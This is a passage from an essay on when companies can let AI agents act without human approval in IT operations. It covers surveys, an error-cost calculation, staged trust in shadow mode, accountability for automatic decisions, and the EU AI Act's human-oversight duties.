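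Surveys of current practice may be more useful than surveys of attitudes. In ITSM.tools' *The State of AI in IT for 2026*, 36% of respondents said their organisation used AI but left final decisions to people. Another 22% let AI make some decisions by itself in specific situations, and 16% fully trusted it to make and carry out operational decisions. The monitoring company Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of AI agents' decisions.

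Some organisations have gone further for certain changes. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on companies that already use autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents either let some changes go live after automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A 19-point fall in one month is larger than one would expect from companies changing their minds, so some of it may reflect differences in who answered. Both figures also combine companies that have given up human review for some changes with companies that only plan to.

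AI already restarts services, isolates suspicious devices and installs patches without approval, according to Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations*. The article describes a survey of 1,500 IT professionals by the software company Ivanti, in which 68% had seen AI produce false output that could have affected operations. Of all respondents, 52% said their team caught the errors in time and 16% said some got through. That 16% is nearly a quarter of those who had seen such errors.

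### The case for delegating faster

Caution also has drawbacks. IBM (2026) argues that when agents make thousands of decisions a day, control can't depend on people approving them. It says companies should build in rules in advance for what an agent can access, when it must stop, and how people can check its decisions afterwards. This applies Horn's 2001 argument to agents, and the argument is stronger now because agents can do much more of the work.

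Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because reviewers miss errors and tire of answering requests. The engineers who would otherwise do the work make mistakes too. An agent that is wrong in 5% of cases may still be better than a tired engineer who is wrong in 8%, but few of the studies above compare agents and engineers directly.

The best argument for faster delegation may be that a company can't get E4 evidence without letting the system act, so a company that requires this evidence before granting any authority will never grant any.

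How much proof it needs depends mainly on the harm a wrong action could do. Suppose *D* is the cost of waiting for an engineer, *p* the chance that the agent's action is wrong, *H* the cost of a wrong action and *c* the share of wrong actions that the engineer would catch. If we ignore needless stops, the earlier rule for when a system should ask a person means that the agent should act alone when

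*c* × *p* × *H* < *D*

Suppose waiting for an engineer's review costs $2,000 and the engineer catches 60% of errors. If a wrong action costs $20,000, the agent should act alone unless it is wrong more than one time in six. If a wrong action costs $1 million, it should act alone only if it is wrong less than one time in 300.

A company can test whether an agent meets these limits by counting consecutive correct actions. If an agent is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct actions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below a limit, the company needs a run of correct actions long enough that an agent with *p* equal to that limit would have only a 5% chance of achieving it.

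| Harm from a wrong action | Highest acceptable error rate | Successes needed without an error | Time needed at one action a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1 in 6 | 17 | 4 months |
| $1 million | 1 in 300 | About 900 | 17 years |

At one action a week, the shop could justify delegating the cheaper decision within months, but never the expensive one from its own record alone. A large cloud company that restarts 2,000 services a day could collect 900 results in less than half a day, which helps explain why restarts have run without approval for so long.

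The calculation assumes that the actions are alike and the agent stays the same. But a company may replace its language model several times a year, and the old model's record is weaker evidence about the new one. The case for faster delegation is therefore good for frequent actions with limited harm, but much weaker for rare actions that could do serious harm, even though the agents may well be good at them.

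### Earning authority one action at a time

Zhao and colleagues come closer to a test for when trust is justified than the founders of autonomic computing did. They set out a path that a company can follow for each kind of action.

The company first records its services, how they depend on each other and who owns them. It then tests the agent on past incidents and compares it with older methods and with what people did at the time. The agent next runs in shadow mode, where it investigates live incidents but can't change anything. After that, it may carry out actions that a person has approved, with a preview, a check afterwards and a way to reverse them. Only repeated success in shadow mode and in small live trials justifies letting the agent act alone. The company should start with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically.

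In shadow mode, the shop would compare the manager's proposed rollbacks with the engineers' decisions for a few months. In a live trial, the manager might roll back a single server and wait for a test to confirm that the server could still read every order. The trial would limit the harm from a wrong rollback and produce some of the evidence that E4 requires, so it also answers the objection that proof can never come first.

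Zhao and colleagues would also take authority away from an agent, returning it to shadow mode if it attempted more unsupported actions or if the information available to it changed. They would keep passwords and general command access out of the language model's reach, so that the limits hold even if the agent's reasoning goes wrong. Bilal and colleagues similarly define an agent's level of autonomy by the tools it can use to read, the tools it can use to make changes, and the checks it can't bypass, so a more capable model with the same tools and checks has no more authority than the one it replaced.

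The path doesn't specify how many successes are enough, and a small company may never have enough incidents to complete it. Such a company would have to rely on its suppliers' evidence, most of which is not yet at E4.

### Which actions have moved

The 2022 practitioners' guidelines presented human supervision as the stage after human participation. By late 2026, people had moved from participating to supervising for some actions but had hardly begun to do so for others.

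| Action | Usual human role | Best evidence for delegating it |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting or adding servers | Out of the loop | Long routine use |
| Investigating a fault | In the loop for whatever happens next | User studies and deployments |
| Preventive action from a short approved list | On the loop or out of it | Fifteen months of live results from Narya |
| Planning and making an unfamiliar repair | In the loop | Benchmarks and one small user study |
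| Releasing new code | Mostly in the loop, with exceptions for some changes | Automated tests of each change |
| Changing approval rules or rollback limits | In the loop | None published |

On-the-loop supervision has therefore not generally replaced in-the-loop approval. The evidence supports allowing frequent, reversible actions without approval when software can check the results. It also supports letting agents investigate freely, provided they can't change anything and people remember that what the agents read may be false. It doesn't yet support letting a general-purpose agent on its own make unfamiliar or irreversible changes to a live service, though a company could reasonably run small trials.

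Companies that have stopped requiring human approval haven't always replaced it with a supervisor. Nobody watches an autoscaler add five servers, and IBM's proposal for agents relies on limits set beforehand and records checked later.

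## Who answers for an automatic decision

Suppose the limits fail, and the software that manages the shop's system carries out a rollback that loses 90 paid orders. Customers will want their goods or their money, and the software can't apologise, pay compensation or lose its job. Some people conclude that humans must stay in governance however skilled the software becomes, because somebody has to be accountable, which here means explaining what happened, putting it right and bearing the consequences. This argument would still apply if the software made fewer mistakes than any engineer, because it doesn't depend on people being better at diagnosing faults or choosing aims.

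Glenn Fink and Deb Frincke, security researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, considered who is responsible for an autonomic system's decisions in *Autonomic computing: freedom or threat?* (2007), an article for system administrators. "Computer programs don't go to jail," they wrote, but some human will face the consequences when a decision goes wrong.

Six groups have a stake in self-managing systems. Owners want to save money, and users want to work faster. Administrators want less drudgery but fear for their jobs. Business partners share the networks and the risks. Lawyers have to determine who is liable, and attackers would like to take over a system that nobody is watching.

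In one example, software buys internet capacity for an online shop. Its policy is to spend as little as possible while covering the peak demand predicted from the previous seven days, so it would buy too little just before a holiday rush. If the software makes the agreement itself, it isn't obvious who is legally bound by it or how people could renegotiate it. In another, an organisation disconnects from a shared network whenever it detects a worm. This protects the organisation but could halt work at a partner that relies on its services and had no say in the policy.

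Fink and Frincke left the question of liability open, but they described a case where the answer is clear. A bidder on eBay sets a maximum price and lets the auction software place the bids. If the software wins, the bidder has to pay, even though they never approved the individual bids. Accountability here requires a person who accepted the limits in advance. Fink and Frincke thought that administrators who were responsible for a system's decisions would want some chance to know about them and intervene, but that involving people in every decision would make such systems pointless.

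Bidding is an easy case because the bidder knows that the worst outcome is paying the maximum price. A shop owner who permits automatic rollbacks has no such limit. The owner could set one by letting the manager act alone only when a rollback would leave at most, say, ten paid orders that the old checkout can't read.

### Assigning responsibility before a fault

A company can decide in advance who will answer for each part of an automatic decision and what records those people will need. The shop might divide responsibility like this.

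| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | The owner | Who preferred an old checkout to no checkout, and why |
| Granting permission | The head of engineering | Which actions the manager could take alone, and up to what loss |
| Describing the release | The programmer | Whether it changed the storage format |
| Being on call | The engineer | When the alert arrived, what it said, and whether the stop control worked |
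| Answering to customers | The owner | Which orders the shop lost, and what it did about them |

With these records, the shop can distinguish failures that look the same to customers. If the programmer never mentioned the new format, the engineer had little chance of spotting the danger. If the programmer did mention it and the head of engineering still allowed unlimited rollbacks, the main mistake was allowing them.

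The log also has to distinguish the software's actions from people's. Fink and Frincke proposed separate digital identities for an autonomic system and its human supervisor, so that a system acting outside its authority would leave its own signature. If the shop's management software uses an engineer's account, a rollback it makes while the engineer is asleep will be logged under the engineer's name. Fink and Frincke also suggested giving systems reputations that would rise or fall with feedback. A poor reputation would be a good reason to withdraw a system's permissions, but it wouldn't compensate anyone the system had harmed.

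*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes that all of a company's AI agents send their questions to people through one shared service. The service would apply the company's rules on when an agent must ask, find the person whose role covers the decision, and record the answer. For example, a financial question might go to a particular manager and a legal one to a compliance officer. This would make it harder for one department to give its agents looser rules without anyone noticing.

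There is no evidence yet that the proposed design improves decisions. Cheng and Cheng also suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, the software may be ready to take those actions alone. But repeated approval can also be a sign of complacency, so a company should check how the approved actions turned out before removing the approval step.

Many companies have less than this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who the engineer reports to, but not whether the engineer could have stopped the rollback.

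### Firms that require approval now

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) in March and April 2026. Their fields included telecommunications, banking, defence and government. The interviews covered AI in software engineering, so they are only indirect evidence about operating infrastructure. Human approval was the default almost everywhere. Many interviewees expected to move to human-on-the-loop supervision, but few had done so.

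One bank required a human in the loop for every AI system. Its engineering lead acknowledged that this held the bank back, but said it had deliberately accepted this to reduce risk. A consultant on underwater vehicles wanted people in the loop at the start, and would then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. In one case the consultant had seen, engineers moved too fast, extending a $5 million vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. It went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. Most of the responsibility probably lay with the engineers who extended the vehicle's autonomy, rather than with whoever was watching it.

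According to the architect at a defence surveillance company, national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions by autonomous systems. Bosch and colleagues report that this rules out human-on-the-loop supervision for those decisions, however capable the technology. The architect also expected the law to change quickly in a war, so it may be a weaker guarantee than it seems.

This is one engineer's account of the law in an unnamed country, and Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that they heard little from lawyers or compliance staff. Requiring a responsible human doesn't obviously mean that a person must approve each action, since a commander could be responsible for the limits, as the eBay bidder is. But killing differs from bidding because no payment can make up for a wrongful death. A society may also think it matters in itself that a person makes the decision to kill.

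Regulated companies generally get their rules from outside, while most others have to write their own. At one government organisation, about 94% of development staff used generative AI daily while managers were still writing the policies. Bosch and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an organisation runs serious risks when it gives AI more authority than its tests, safeguards and oversight can support, and creates needless friction when it gives AI less.

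### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse that output and bring the system to a safe stop. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that some systems should have built-in constraints that they can't override.

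These general rules allow a human to be on the loop, because they don't make the system wait for approval. Among high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires approval only for those used for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border authorities.

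Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations and people that use a high-risk system in their work. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. The deployer can otherwise organise the work as it likes.

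### When self-managing infrastructure counts as high-risk

Most self-managing infrastructure will probably fall outside these rules. The high-risk list includes AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret this narrowly. The section on critical infrastructure requires a safety component to protect the infrastructure directly against risks of physical harm to people or property, and the organisation using it to be one that a member state has formally identified as critical.

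AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre is therefore high-risk if the operator has that status. AI that predicts network load, optimises a network or manages trouble tickets is not high-risk, according to the European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*. The category also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity, and so excludes much of what IBM called self-protection.

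By this test the shop's manager is almost certainly not high-risk, because losing orders isn't physical harm. Software that adjusts a data centre's fans to save energy probably isn't high-risk either, but software that shuts down overheating equipment to prevent a fire might be. A simple autoscaler may not even be an AI system under the Act, whose definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, because an autoscaler can just apply a formula.

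A company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human approver, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with that principle. AI that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about shutdowns is high-risk, but AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not. The guidelines are not law, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

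The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. For AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as radio equipment and cableways, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

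Listed systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. For most companies that run servers, Articles 14 and 26 are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a legal obligation.

### Blame without control

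A company can appear to meet the demand for accountability by naming the engineer on call, but that engineer could then take the blame for a mistake they didn't have the time, knowledge or power to prevent. At the shop, the rollback might finish before the engineer can reach a laptop. The alert might not mention the storage format, or the engineer's account might let them watch the rollback but not halt it.

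Requiring approval doesn't solve this problem. An engineer who spends three minutes on each action can approve or reject 160 in an eight-hour shift. If 5 actions in 1,000 are wrong and the engineer catches 60% of those, about one wrong action gets through every three shifts. Over 220 shifts, the engineer's name would appear in the log beside about 70 wrong approvals. Anyone investigating one of them might conclude that the engineer was careless, even though the engineer did as well as the company could reasonably expect.

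Article 26 deals with part of the problem by requiring that overseers have the training to understand what they are looking at and the authority to stop it. Neither article explicitly mentions time, though oversight could hardly be effective without it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. Judging overseers this way is fair only if a person could have followed those instructions. One engineer facing 2,000 automatic actions a day could not reasonably be told to check every alert.

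A drill can show whether the engineer has enough control to be responsible for the outcome. If a competent engineer who gets a clear alert can't stop the rollback in time, the person who let the manager act that quickly should answer for a bad rollback. The engineer can still be accountable for narrower duties, such as being reachable as agreed and reporting a broken stop control.

### Responsibility that rests on the organisation

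Another reply to the accountability argument is that the company itself can be responsible. The shop chose to automate its rollbacks and keeps the savings. It made the contracts with its customers and has the money for refunds. Article 26 already works this way, because a deployer can be a "legal person" such as a company under the definition in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*. Most customers who have lost an order probably care more about a refund than about which employee was on duty.

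If this is right, accountability is a good reason for people to write policies, grant permissions and answer for results. It doesn't by itself justify having someone approve each action, or even watch the system all night. That person has to be useful in some other way, normally by preventing harm.

But a company can't go to jail either, and if everyone shares a responsibility, nobody may act on it. Companies therefore still need to name individuals. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes one way to do this. The code asks companies that make general-purpose AI models to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must also get adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

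A company that runs servers could adapt this. The shop's owner might oversee the risk of automatic rollbacks, and the head of engineering might own it. The on-call team could monitor the rollbacks, while someone outside the team checked that the limits worked. The engineer on duty would then be one of several accountable people, and the more senior ones would have the power to change the policy.

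Responsibility can also extend to a supplier. If the shop buys its management software and the software ignores a limit the shop set, the shop would have good grounds to blame the supplier. If the shop never set a limit, its case would be much weaker. The contract should settle who pays in each situation, but the shop will also need logs that show what limit was in force and whether the software or a person started the rollback.
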